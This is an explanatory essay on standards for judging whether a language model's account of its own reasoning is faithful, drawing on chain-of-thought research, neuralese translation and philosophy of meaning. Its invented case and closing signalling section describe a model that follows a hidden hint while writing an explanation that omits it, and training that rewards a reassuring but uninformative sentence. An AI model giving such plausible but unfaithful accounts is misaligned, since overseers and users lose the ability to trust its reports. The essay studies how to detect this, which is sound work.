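# Belief-matching and content-matching standards for judging whether an AI's reported reasoning is faithful

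## Three ways to check a model's account of its own reasoning

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The activations it computes while processing a given text make up its internal state. Nobody can read these numbers the way they read a sentence. But a model can also write an explanation of how it reached an answer, and the people who use and study these systems want to know whether such explanations are faithful, meaning true to what actually happened.

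A report here is any text offered as an account of how a model reached an output. The most familiar kind is the chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 13 cm using Pythagoras' theorem, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. The model can read its earlier words as it writes, so it may have used the written 13 in the sum, but it may also have reached 30 another way.

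An explanation given afterwards differs in that it cannot have helped to produce the answer. When a user asks the model how it got 30, the model has already produced the 30.

In a third sort of report, a second model writes the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a method. One network turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong.

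Every report also has a reader, who may be a person, another model, or the model that wrote it.

### Faithful and plausible

A report can be convincing without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Suppose engineers train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model that makes decisions. The generator will learn to produce similar explanations, but nothing in that training makes its output reflect how the decision-making model works.

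They illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since a clumsy one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so the grades measure plausibility instead. They also distrust practical usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, and to show why, they invent a system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to the model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights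 go with correct answers, even though the highlights are deliberately wrong about which words mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict makes sense. An explanation is an approximation, so it leaves things out, and a critic who looks long enough will find a case where it fails. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. It is harder to say what a "reasoning process" is and how to compare a paragraph of English with one. They found no standard definition, only a collection of tests whose users seldom stated the assumptions behind them. The three standards below are different ways of supplying that definition.

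### An invented case

A model receives a multiple-choice question with options A to D and, above them, a note that an expert favours B. The model answers B and writes, "I eliminated A, C and D, so the answer is B," without mentioning the note.

The model may have weighed the options and found fault with three of them, or it may have copied the expert's answer. The sentence would look the same and be equally plausible either way. Knowing that B is correct doesn't help, since a model can reach a correct answer by copying. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) similarly argues that checking written steps against the correct steps cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from a justification composed afterward.

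It will sometimes matter whether the model wrote its sentence before or after answering. Most of what follows applies to both.

### Agreement with the internal state

Under the content-matching standard, a report is faithful if what it states matches what the model's internal state represents. "Content-matching" is only a descriptive label for one way of defining what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.

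To apply it to the invented case, an investigator would look in the activations for something that represents A as ruled out, and do the same for C and D. This requires access to the activations and a method for decoding them, and the verdict can be no more reliable than the decoding. Barez and colleagues note that the less demanding methods, such as training a small classifier to detect a property in the activations, give coarse or correlational results, while finer-grained methods scale poorly.

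The investigator must also decide how much a report has to cover. Suppose the activations represent the three eliminations and also the expert's preference. The report passes if everything in it only has to match something in the activations, but it may fail if it must also include everything important, because it omits the expert's preference. Barez and colleagues take the stricter view that an explanation should disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every computation.

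But a model may represent something without using it. Because the model processed the note, its activations will probably contain some trace of it even if the note didn't affect the answer. Finding that trace doesn't settle whether the report should have mentioned the note. Barez and colleagues therefore add to their definition a requirement that the conclusion causally depend on the written steps. They also list soundness, meaning correct reasoning. They grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then call all their conditions jointly necessary. On a plain content-matching view, an accurate report of a bad inference is faithful.

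### The beliefs of a reader

Under the belief-matching standard, a report is faithful if it leaves a specified reader with true beliefs about the model. The term comes from research on translating the messages that trained agents send each other. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) matched messages by the beliefs they produce in a listener. Their wider aim was to help users "form true beliefs" about such systems.

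For this purpose a belief is a probability distribution: a list of possibilities with a number for each, the numbers adding up to 1. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, has Alice send letters to Bob over a noisy telephone line. Bob hears a letter y and, knowing how the line garbles things, estimates the probability that Alice sent x:

P(x | y) = P(x, y) / P(y)

Bob divides how often x is sent and y is heard together by how often he hears y at all. A reader of a report is in the same position, except that the hidden thing is a fact about a model.

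Suppose a reader of the invented case wants to predict what the model would answer if the note named C instead, and only B and C are serious possibilities. Before seeing the report, the reader gives each a probability of 0.5. The report suggests that the model judged the options on their merits, so a reader who trusts it moves to 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. Now suppose the model is run many times with the altered note and answers C in 80% of runs and B in 20%.

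The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the reader's belief Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

The sum is over all the possibilities, and p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to each one. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is about 0.28 bits for the reader's starting belief and about 1.97 bits after the report. The report has left this reader worse informed, so it fails. The KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, so it is not strictly a distance between two beliefs, though people often call it one and the picture is useful. Swapping P and Q in the last calculation gives 1.65 bits.

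A second reader has seen models follow notes like this one, so they discount the report and end up giving C a probability of 0.75. The divergence is now about 0.01 bits, a nearly perfect match, even though the text is the same. It would be odd to credit the report for that, because it contributed nothing if this reader already gave C 0.75 before reading it. The evidence for a belief-matching verdict therefore has to include who the reader is and what they believed before and after reading the report.

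A belief-matching check also has to specify which question the reader's beliefs are about. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting system, for example, form true beliefs about whether the model is right but false beliefs about which words it relied on. Someone must also find the true answer independently of the reader's beliefs, by running the model or examining its internal state.

Mutual information is a related quantity that applies to many reports taken together. In Witten's words, it measures "how much we learn about X by observing Y". Let X be whether the note decided the answer, and Y whether the model mentioned the note. If notes decide half the answers and the model mentions them in exactly those cases, Y carries one bit about X, which is the maximum. If the model writes its sentence about elimination every time, Y carries no information about X. Mutual information can also be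 at its maximum when every report is false. If the model mentions the note only when the note did *not* matter, Y still carries one bit, because a reader who knows about the reversal can recover the truth every time. A reader who takes the reports literally will be wrong every time.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use a conditional version in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They count a chain of thought as complete if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the chain of thought is known. The sentence in the invented case gives away the answer B, so it could pass this test even if the note was the reason the model wrote it. Jia and colleagues also require that the answer depend causally on the chain of thought, which they note "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

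### Changing something

Under the intervention standard, a report is faithful if its claims hold when someone changes the input, the report or the internal state. Intervening on something means setting its value, overriding whatever normally determines it, while leaving other causal processes unchanged.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how intervening differs from observing correlations. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her more likely to eat bananas and more likely to get migraines. The bananas themselves don't affect her migraines. Because of the deficiency, she has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the days when she doesn't. If she instead decides whether to eat a banana regardless of her potassium level, the correlation disappears, and the chance of a migraine is 26% either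 way.

Notes from experts could mislead an observer in the same way. If the model and the expert are both usually right, the model will answer B more often when the expert favours B, even if it ignores every note. The correct answer explains the correlation, as potassium did in the earlier example. An investigator can test whether the note matters by keeping the question fixed, changing the note to favour C, and running the model again. If the answer changes to C, the note influenced it, and the model's account of its reasoning left that out. Researchers run experiments of this kind, called hint tests.

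*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats faithful self-description as consistency between a model's descriptions of its behaviour and what it does on other inputs. Read literally, "I eliminated A, C and D" suggests that the model would have answered B without the note, and anyone who can run the model can check this by removing the note.

If the model wrote the report before answering, the investigator could instead edit the report, replacing the words about C with "C fits best", and let the model continue. If it still answers B, the original step about C probably had little effect on the answer. This edit helps show whether the model used what it wrote, whereas changing the note helps show what the report omits. The investigator could also leave all the text alone and suppress the activations that represent the note.

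All of these results are hard to interpret. If the answer stays at B after the note is removed, the note may still have been one of two reasons that were each enough to produce B. Barez and colleagues stress that a network can reach the same conclusion by several routes. A changed answer can also mislead, because an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may be reacting to that strangeness. Even if the model had mentioned the note, this wouldn't show whether it really eliminated A.

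### Four ways the model could have reached B

The table applies the standards to four ways the model could have produced the same sentence. In each case, the intervention changes the note to name C, and the reader is the trusting one, who still expects the model to answer B.

| What happened | Content-matching | Belief-matching | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied the expert's letter | Fails: no eliminations inside | Fails: the model switches to C | Fails |
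| The model weighed the options and ignored the note | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The note set the model looking for faults in A, C and D, and it found some | Passes, unless omissions count | Fails: the model now finds faults in A, B and D | Fails |
| The note and the eliminations were each enough for B | Passes, unless omissions count | Open: the two now conflict | Open; deleting the note would leave B in place |

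The last two columns agree only because the reader is predicting what the intervention checks. In the third row, a reader who wondered only whether the model had found fault with A would form a true belief, but the report would still fail the intervention check. In the second row, a suspicious reader who expects models to follow experts would wrongly predict C, even though the report was true and complete.

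The third history is the hard case for content-matching. The model did eliminate A, C and D, and an investigator with perfect access to its activations would find those eliminations, but the model would have eliminated B if the note had been different.

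## Translating agents' messages by the beliefs they produce

Andreas and colleagues developed belief-matching for a simpler problem than the invented case. They worked with pairs of small neural networks, called agents, that play cooperative games and send each other messages. In one game, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. At each step, each agent receives an observation and the other agent's latest message, picks an action, and sends a message back. Each message is a list of 64 numbers.

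The agents develop their code during training, without anyone assigning these numbers a meaning. Training adjusts both agents toward a higher shared reward, and the adjustments pass backward through the message from the receiver to the sender. Andreas and colleagues call the resulting code "neuralese". Many different codes would work. The cars might send their exact coordinates at every step, or they might send a signal only when entering and leaving the intersection, and a person looking at the numbers can't tell which.

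Andreas and colleagues tried to translate the messages into English. Translation software normally learns from parallel text, such as one document in two languages, but none exists for neuralese because nobody speaks it. Researchers could pair the messages that a person and an agent send in the same situation, but the two may communicate different things. A person at the intersection might type "going north" where the agent would send its coordinates.

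### What a translation should preserve

One option is to ignore this worry and translate by co-occurrence. For an agent's message z, the co-occurrence criterion picks the English phrase z′ with the highest p(z′ | z), the probability that a person uses z′ in the situations where the agent sends z. In a talk about the work, Andreas and colleagues give an example where this fails. Faced with a difficult formula, one speaker answers "not sure" and another answers "yes". Because the two phrases occur in the same situations, the criterion translates "not sure" as "yes", even though they mean different things.

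A translator could instead consider a message's effect on the listener, the usual term for the reader in this research. It could try to make the listener act as they would have after the original message, which means preserving p(u | z, y), the probability of each action u given the message z and whatever the listener can see, y. Or it could try to make the listener believe the same things about the speaker's situation x, which means preserving p(x | z, y). Andreas and colleagues call the first approach pragmatic and the second semantic. The two will often agree, but a small example shows how they can differ.

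A game has three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, and a large shape with few sides. The speaker is secretly given one of them as the target, and the listener must pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches the target's size. The speaker's language has a name for every shape, but the listener's has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A translator has to choose which of those two words to use for "hexagon".

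A listener who understood "hexagon" would give the hexagon a probability of 1. "Many" fits two of the shapes, so it gives the hexagon a probability of 1/2. The KL divergence between those beliefs is 1 × ln(1 / ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69. (This is one bit in the units used earlier, but a later result requires natural logarithms.) "Few" gives the hexagon a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite. If translations are judged by the beliefs they produce, "many" is the better one.

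"Few" is the better translation for getting the lever right. A listener who hears it expects the large shape with few sides and correctly pulls "large", despite having the wrong shape in mind, while one who hears "many" can only guess. A translator designed only to get the lever right would therefore have to "lie", as Andreas and colleagues put it. They choose the semantic approach because they want people both to understand the agents and to play alongside them.

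The order of the two beliefs in the divergence is useful because it makes the criterion penalize invented detail far more than vagueness. Translating "hexagon" as the vaguer "many" gives a divergence of ln 2, while translating "many" as "hexagon" gives an infinite divergence, because the translation rules out a shape that the original allowed.

### From a belief to a score

In the talk, Andreas and colleagues start from the idea that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true, and they replace those conditions with probabilities. The listener works backward from a message to the speaker's situation, as Bob did from a garbled letter, using Bayes' rule:

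β(z, y) = p(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x | y) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′ | y)

Here p(x | y) is how likely the situation x was before the message arrived, and p(z | x) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to send z. The sum covers every situation x′ that the speaker might be in. (The paper prints p(y | x) in place of p(x | y), which gives the same answer when all the speaker's situations are equally likely to begin with.) The message z can be a vector as well as a phrase. The listener must know p(z | x), and Andreas and colleagues assume that the speaker and listener share it, much as speakers of one language share what the philosopher David Lewis called a convention.

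A phrase might match a message in one context but not in another, so the score is an average:

q(z, z′) = E[ D(β(z, y) ‖ β(z′, y)) | z, z′ ]

D is the KL divergence. The average E weights each pair of situations according to how often it occurs and how likely speakers are to send z and z′ in it. A score of zero means the two messages produce the same belief wherever both might occur. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest score.

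Weighting by both messages can make every weight zero. No speaker calls a hexagon "few", for example, so the score for that pair is strictly undefined rather than infinite. This rarely happens in practice, because a fitted model of how people talk gives every phrase at least a tiny probability in every situation.

For colours or car positions, there are far too many situations to add up, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score by sampling:

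1. Fit two speaker models. The first gives the probability that the agent sends a certain vector in a certain situation. (The agent's own rule also depends on its memory of earlier steps, so they train a separate model that imitates it without the memory.) The second gives the probability that a person uses a certain phrase there, and it learns this from human examples.
2. Draw a random situation for the speaker and one for the listener.
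3. Draw some distractors, which are other situations the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees.
4. Find how likely z is in the true situation and in each distractor, and rescale these numbers to add up to 1. The result is a small-scale version of the listener's belief. Do the same for z′.
5. Compute the divergence between the two lists.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and take the weighted average.
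7. Do this for every phrase in the inventory, and keep the phrase with the lowest average.

Suppose there is one distractor, and the agent is three times as likely to send z in the true situation as in the distractor. The listener's belief is then 0.75 and 0.25. A phrase that people use 3% of the time in the true situation and 1% of the time in the distractor gives the same belief, so its divergence is zero. A phrase that people use half the time in both leaves the listener at 0.5 and 0.5, for a divergence of about 0.13. The rare phrase is the better translation because the listener's belief depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

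In the last step, the translator returns the phrase with the lowest score, however high that score is. In the talk's illustration, four phrases score 0.2, 0.5, 2.3 and 9.7, and the translator returns the phrase with 0.2. If the lowest score had been 9.7, it would have returned that phrase, and a person reading the translation would have had no way to know that the score was so high.

The method also ignores what the vectors look like. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a later attempt to translate neuralese in which almost any two messages looked alike. Whether or not the messages concerned the same rule, their average similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. After the experimenters subtracted the average message from each one, the similarity fell to 0.25 for messages about the same rule and −0.07 for messages about different rules, with a wide spread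 around both. A component that every message contains can't change a Bayesian listener's beliefs, since it is equally likely in every situation. But fitting the speaker model still requires finding the small part that varies.

### What matching beliefs guarantees

Preferring true beliefs to correct actions had a price in the lever game. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on that price, which they call Proposition 1. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the listener always picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the translation has a score of at most D, then

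expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof first converts KL divergences into total variation distances, which are more convenient to work with. The total variation distance δ between two beliefs is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the same bound holds for averages, so the average δ across contexts is at most √(D/2).

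If we evaluate the action that the listener would have chosen after the original message by the translated belief instead of the original one, its expected reward drops by at most δ, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The listener who received the translation may prefer another action, but only if that action is at least as good under the translated belief. Evaluating the new action by the original belief lowers its expected reward by at most another δ. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ, which on average is no more than 2√(D/2), or √(2D).

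The written proof has one loose step, where an average over contexts in which both messages are likely becomes an average over all contexts. This is valid when what the listener sees is independent of what the speaker sees, which won't be true of every game.

A score D of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1, and a score of 0.02 limits it to 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the guarantee tells us nothing, because the limit is then at least 1, the whole range of the reward. Translating "hexagon" as "many", the example that motivated the guarantee, scored 0.69, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

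It also works in only one direction. Closely matching beliefs lead to nearly equal rewards, but equal rewards don't imply matching beliefs, since "few" earned the full reward with a false belief. The translation also preserves only the belief that the original message would have produced, which may not be very informative. A perfect translation won't reveal where an agent's car is if the agent's messages carry no information about its location.

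Proposition 2 deals with people and agents who choose to communicate different things. Suppose that people follow several strategies that share no phrases. For example, nine drivers in ten might announce that they are entering the intersection, while one in ten gives a position. If the agent sends positions, and each of its messages has an exact counterpart (a score of zero) among the position phrases and none among the announcements, then the translator will use only position phrases, even though few people do. A translator using the co-occurrence criterion would choose the announcements because they are more common. The proposition follows directly from the definition of the score, but it requires at least one human strategy to match the agent's, and Andreas and colleagues stress that both propositions concern idealised games.

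### Colours, birds and cars

The researchers tested the method on three games. In the colour game, both players see two colours, and the speaker has to convey which one is the target. The English inventory included every individual word that appeared at least five times in a public collection of colour names. The bird game works the same way but uses photographs, and its inventory was the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in a set of written bird descriptions. For the driving game, the researchers paid workers on the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk to play in pairs. The workers steered around 8-by-8 grids in an imaginary fog and could send messages of one to three words. They played 382 games, and the researchers kept 100 of these for testing.

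To grade a translation, the researchers gave it to a listener together with two situations and asked which one the speaker had been in. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. For translations into English the listener should be a person, but the researchers wanted an automatic test, so they simulated the listener with a simple regression model that scores how well a set of words fits a situation, ignoring word order. They report that the model matched people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

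Those three figures are identical to the simulated listener's scores on messages written by people, so the comparison probably shows that this listener can recover what a human speaker was describing. The figures don't show whether a human listener would make the same choices after reading a translation.

The table gives the share of correct choices. In the last column, the listener receives messages in its own language and needs no translation.

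| Game | Translation | Random phrase | Co-occurrence | Belief-matching | Shared language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | Neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | Neuralese to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
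| Driving | English to neuralese | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief-matching does better than co-occurrence in every row. In the colour game, the simulated person does slightly better with translated neuralese than with real human colour names. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than the people, and that the translation preserved it.

The translations are at least readable. The best words for one colour message were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and for another "olive", "puke" and "pea". One bird message was translated as "large bird, black wings, black crown" and another as "small brown, light brown, dark brown". The researchers infer that the agent relied on coarse features such as size and colour. That may be right, but the translator had only 50 stock phrases to choose from, so it would have used one of them even for a message about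 something they don't cover.

The test also somewhat favours belief-matching over co-occurrence, because it measures almost the same thing that belief-matching optimises. In addition, the translator's model of human speakers and the simulated human listener learned from the same human data. If both learned the same error about a word from that data, the scores wouldn't reveal it.

In the driving game, a simulated person who reads the belief-matching translation picks the wrong situation 43% of the time, and one who reads the co-occurrence translation does so more than half the time. These error rates are high partly because such messages don't fully identify the car's situation even when both sides share a language.

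A second driving test measured rewards. An agent drove alongside a recording of a human player and received translations of the human's messages. The recorded player couldn't respond, so this tested only translation into neuralese. The agent's average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.54 with belief-matching, and it completed 67% of games with either co-occurrence or belief-matching. Two agents using neuralese earned 1.93, though each had a partner who could react. Only this test measured something that belief-matching doesn't directly optimise, and the improvement over co-occurrence was small.

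### Translating from text alone

All of this depends on knowing which situations the messages came from. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' messages without that information. In their game, a sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a receiver has to pick the photograph out of ten. The translation software gets a collection of these messages and a collection of English picture captions. Nothing links the messages to the captions, so the software can use only statistical patterns in the two sets of text. It first learns English, then adapts to the agents' messages, and then trains by translating in both directions and repairing corrupted sentences.

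Levy and colleagues write that Andreas, Dragan and Klein relied on parallel data, but the three said in their 2017 paper that they did not. The disagreement is mostly about what "parallel data" means. The 2017 method doesn't use vectors paired with their correct translations, but it does require data on what the agents and people were looking at when they produced their messages, whereas the 2025 translator works without the photographs.

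Levy and colleagues graded the translations mainly by comparing them with captions that people had written for the same photographs. Scores on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences with a maximum of 100, ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 depending on how the game chose the competing photographs. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and a similar system translating Chinese captions into English scored 5.65. The translator clearly recovers some content, but it also adds details that aren't in the photographs. One translation ends with "and a mouse" when the photograph contains none. Levy and colleagues suggest that the software was trained on captions of a narrow range of lengths and padded its output to match. Under the 2017 criterion, that kind of addition is the mistake penalized most heavily, whereas BLEU deducts only a little for a few extra words.

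Grading against captions has a deeper problem, because a caption may not describe what the sender conveyed. In the hardest version of the game, all ten photographs show the same kind of object, such as giraffes. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents then communicate about features like camera angle, background and object size. Yet translations of those messages score 7.4, better than in two of the three other versions. If they are right, a translation could match the caption by mentioning a giraffe and still get the message wrong. The receiver would be a better judge than the caption, and Levy and colleagues propose a check of this kind for future work. They would translate a message into English and back, then have the receiver evaluate how much of the original had survived.

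### When the message is about the speaker's own computation

*Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018) presents belief-matching as a way to explain how models behave. The 2017 paper suggests extending it to any network in which one part encodes information and another decodes it, a description that also fits Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. But a model's account of its own reasoning differs from a message about a colour.

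In the games, the researchers generate the speaker's situation, so they can list the possible situations, calculate how likely each one is, and check the listener's guess against the truth. When a model describes how it reached an answer, the situation is a computation inside the model. Nobody has a list of the computations it might have carried out, or a plain-language record of the one it did carry out.

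The English data needed for this kind of translation is also missing. Andreas and colleagues could learn what "magenta" conveys because people had looked at colours and named them. No person has ever had a given set of a model's activations, so there are no transcripts of people describing that situation.

The approach also assumes that the speaker and listener share p(z | x). Two agents that train together have good reason to agree on how speakers behave, but a person reading a model's explanation may rely on what they know about explanations written by people. Suppose that the model in the invented case was equally likely to copy the expert's letter or weigh the options, and that it writes "I eliminated A, C and D" 90% of the time either way. A reader who knows this stays at 0.5 for weighing after reading the sentence. A reader who expects a candid author might assume that the sentence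 appears 90% of the time after real weighing and only 10% of the time after copying, and so move to 0.9. Both readers have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same sentence, yet their beliefs diverge by 0.51, just past the point where Proposition 1 stops giving any guarantee.

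## What a report means, and to whom

Those two readers disagreed even though both understood the English. Their disagreement raises an older philosophical question about what connects a sentence with the thing it means. Philosophers have mainly explained this connection by the conditions that make the sentence true, the speaker's intentions, the habits that speaker and audience share, or the work of an interpreter. They were thinking about people, so each explanation depends on something that a language model may lack.

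### The conditions that make a sentence true

In 1967 the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of meaning could take the form of a theory of truth. He wanted to explain how people with finite minds can understand an unlimited number of sentences. They must learn a limited stock of words and rules and use them to work out what each sentence means. For German, such a theory would yield statements like this: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

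Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, builds a miniature theory of this kind for French. "Marie" refers to Mary and "Jean" refers to John. A sentence made up of a name, "aime" and another name is true exactly when the first person loves the second. Putting "Ce n'est pas le cas que" in front of a sentence reverses its truth value. Anyone who knows these rules can work out that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true exactly when John doesn't love Mary, even if they have never seen the sentence.

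The meaning of "I" and of past-tense verbs depends on who is speaking and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that a sentence is therefore true or false only as used by a particular speaker at a particular time. When a model writes "I eliminated A, C and D", the sentence is true if and only if that model had already eliminated those options. This is the content-matching standard applied to a single sentence. The standard assumes that "eliminated" has a settled meaning for networks. We know roughly what it is for a person to eliminate an option, but somebody has to decide which activations would count as a model doing the same.

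A well-known objection to Davidson's account of meaning is that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, since both halves are true, yet it doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. Davidson replied in part that a proper theory has to hold in situations that never occurred. If snow were black and grass were still green, "snow is white" would be false, so the "if and only if" claim would fail.

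The same difficulty arises with a model's reports. If the model both found fault with A, C and D and answered B in every case collected so far, its sentence about elimination might depend on finding those faults or only on answering B. An investigator may have to intervene to find out which.

### What the speaker intends

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles in the natural sense, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell can mean, in the nonnatural sense, that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. A model's activations resemble the spots because they result from a process whether or not anyone wants to communicate. A written report at least appears to have nonnatural meaning, as the rings do.

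Grice then tried to define the second kind. On his definition, a person means something by an act if they intend it to make an audience believe that thing, intend the audience to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to help produce the belief. The first intention alone is not enough. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends to make the detective believe that its owner is the killer, but the handkerchief doesn't mean this. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw his conclusions even if he thinks I dropped it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will convince him only if he thinks I am trying to tell him something.

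This definition concerns the beliefs a speaker intends to produce in an audience, and readers may form different ones. It therefore supports the belief-matching standard less than it seems to. Grice rejected an earlier theory that tied meaning to whatever a sign tends to make people believe. Hearing that Jones is an athlete tends to make people think Jones is tall, but "tall" is not part of what "athlete" means. Similarly, a reader who sees "I eliminated A, C and D" and concludes that the expert's note played no part has added something to what the report means.

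If a model has no communicative intentions, a reader who takes its report as an attempt to tell them something is relying on an intention that isn't there. The report may still be useful as evidence, as spots are to a doctor diagnosing a disease, but then the reader needs to know how often this kind of sentence accompanies this kind of reasoning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models do lack these intentions and that their outputs therefore have no literal meaning. They imagine a woman called Sita who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention settles what "bat" means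 here. For her to have this intention, it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to use the word, even without a conscious plan.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a model plays this role. Software first cuts the text into fragments chosen for efficiency, and the model gives "bat" the same vector in both senses. Training then rewards the model only for predicting fragments. But the point about the vector applies only to the model's first step, since later steps mix in information from the surrounding words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues decoded from a model's activations which person lived in which country, according to the text it had just read. A fixed vector for the name "Greg" couldn't have contained that information. The experiment shows that a model can keep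 track of more than the form of a word, though not that it intends to communicate anything.

Other philosophers think the model's words could have meanings without any such intention. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Lucy has read only one thing about the mathematician Peano, and it was false. She can still refer to him because she picked up the name from people who use it for him, and a model trained on human writing might pick up words in the same way. Following Saul Kripke, Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without intending anything. The reply is that, unlike a photocopier, a model composes new text instead of preserving what an author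 wrote.

If models can borrow meanings, "I eliminated A, C and D" is true or false in ordinary English, as content-matching requires. If they can't, the sentence is neither true nor false until a reader gives it a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers do this, and they call the result "ersatz" meaning. When a chatbot is asked whether any mammals fly and produces a sentence containing the word "bats", readers assume the word means the animal, since the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and false. They pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and they learn something true. So even on this sceptical view, an investigator can ask whether a report leaves its reader with true beliefs.

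### Signals that need no intentions

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) treats meaning as a solution to a coordination problem. One of his examples is Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as Revere and the man in the tower both used it.

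The simplest version of Lewis's game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. A sender sees the state and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the sender is a model and the receiver is its reader. In one state the expert's note decided the answer, and in the other the model weighed the options. The model can write "I followed the note" or "I eliminated A, C and D". The right act for the reader is to check the answer if the note decided it and to accept it if the model weighed the options. The model has four possible rules for choosing a sentence and the reader has four for choosing an act, which gives 16 combinations. If the two states are equally likely, and the right act scores 1 and the wrong act 0, two combinations always score 1, two always score 0, and the other twelve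 average 0.5.

One of the two perfect combinations is ordinary English. The other is the reversed code from earlier, in which the model writes about elimination only when it followed the note, and the reader knows this. For the model and this reader, but not for an outsider, the sentence about elimination means that the note decided the answer, and it is true each time the model writes it. So Lewis's account supports the belief-matching standard and explains why an investigator has to specify the reader.

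Lewis assumed that senders and receivers are rational, know a lot about each other and mostly want the same outcomes. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain that Brian Skyrms later dropped the first two assumptions. Signals can acquire stable uses through natural selection, trial-and-error learning or any other process that keeps successful habits and discards the rest. The agents that Andreas and colleagues studied developed their code this way, and we can explain it without crediting them with intentions.

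The assumption of common interest is harder to drop. Suppose training rewards a model whenever the reader accepts its answer. If readers accept answers that come with "I eliminated A, C and D" but check answers that don't, the model earns the most reward by writing that sentence every time. The sentence then carries no information, and a sensible reader will ignore it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of games with three states, in which the degree of common interest strongly predicted whether informative signals could last. Such signals could last even in a few games where the two sides ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state.

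A signalling convention also requires each side to adapt to the other, and a person who reads a model's report as if a human had written it has not adapted to the model.

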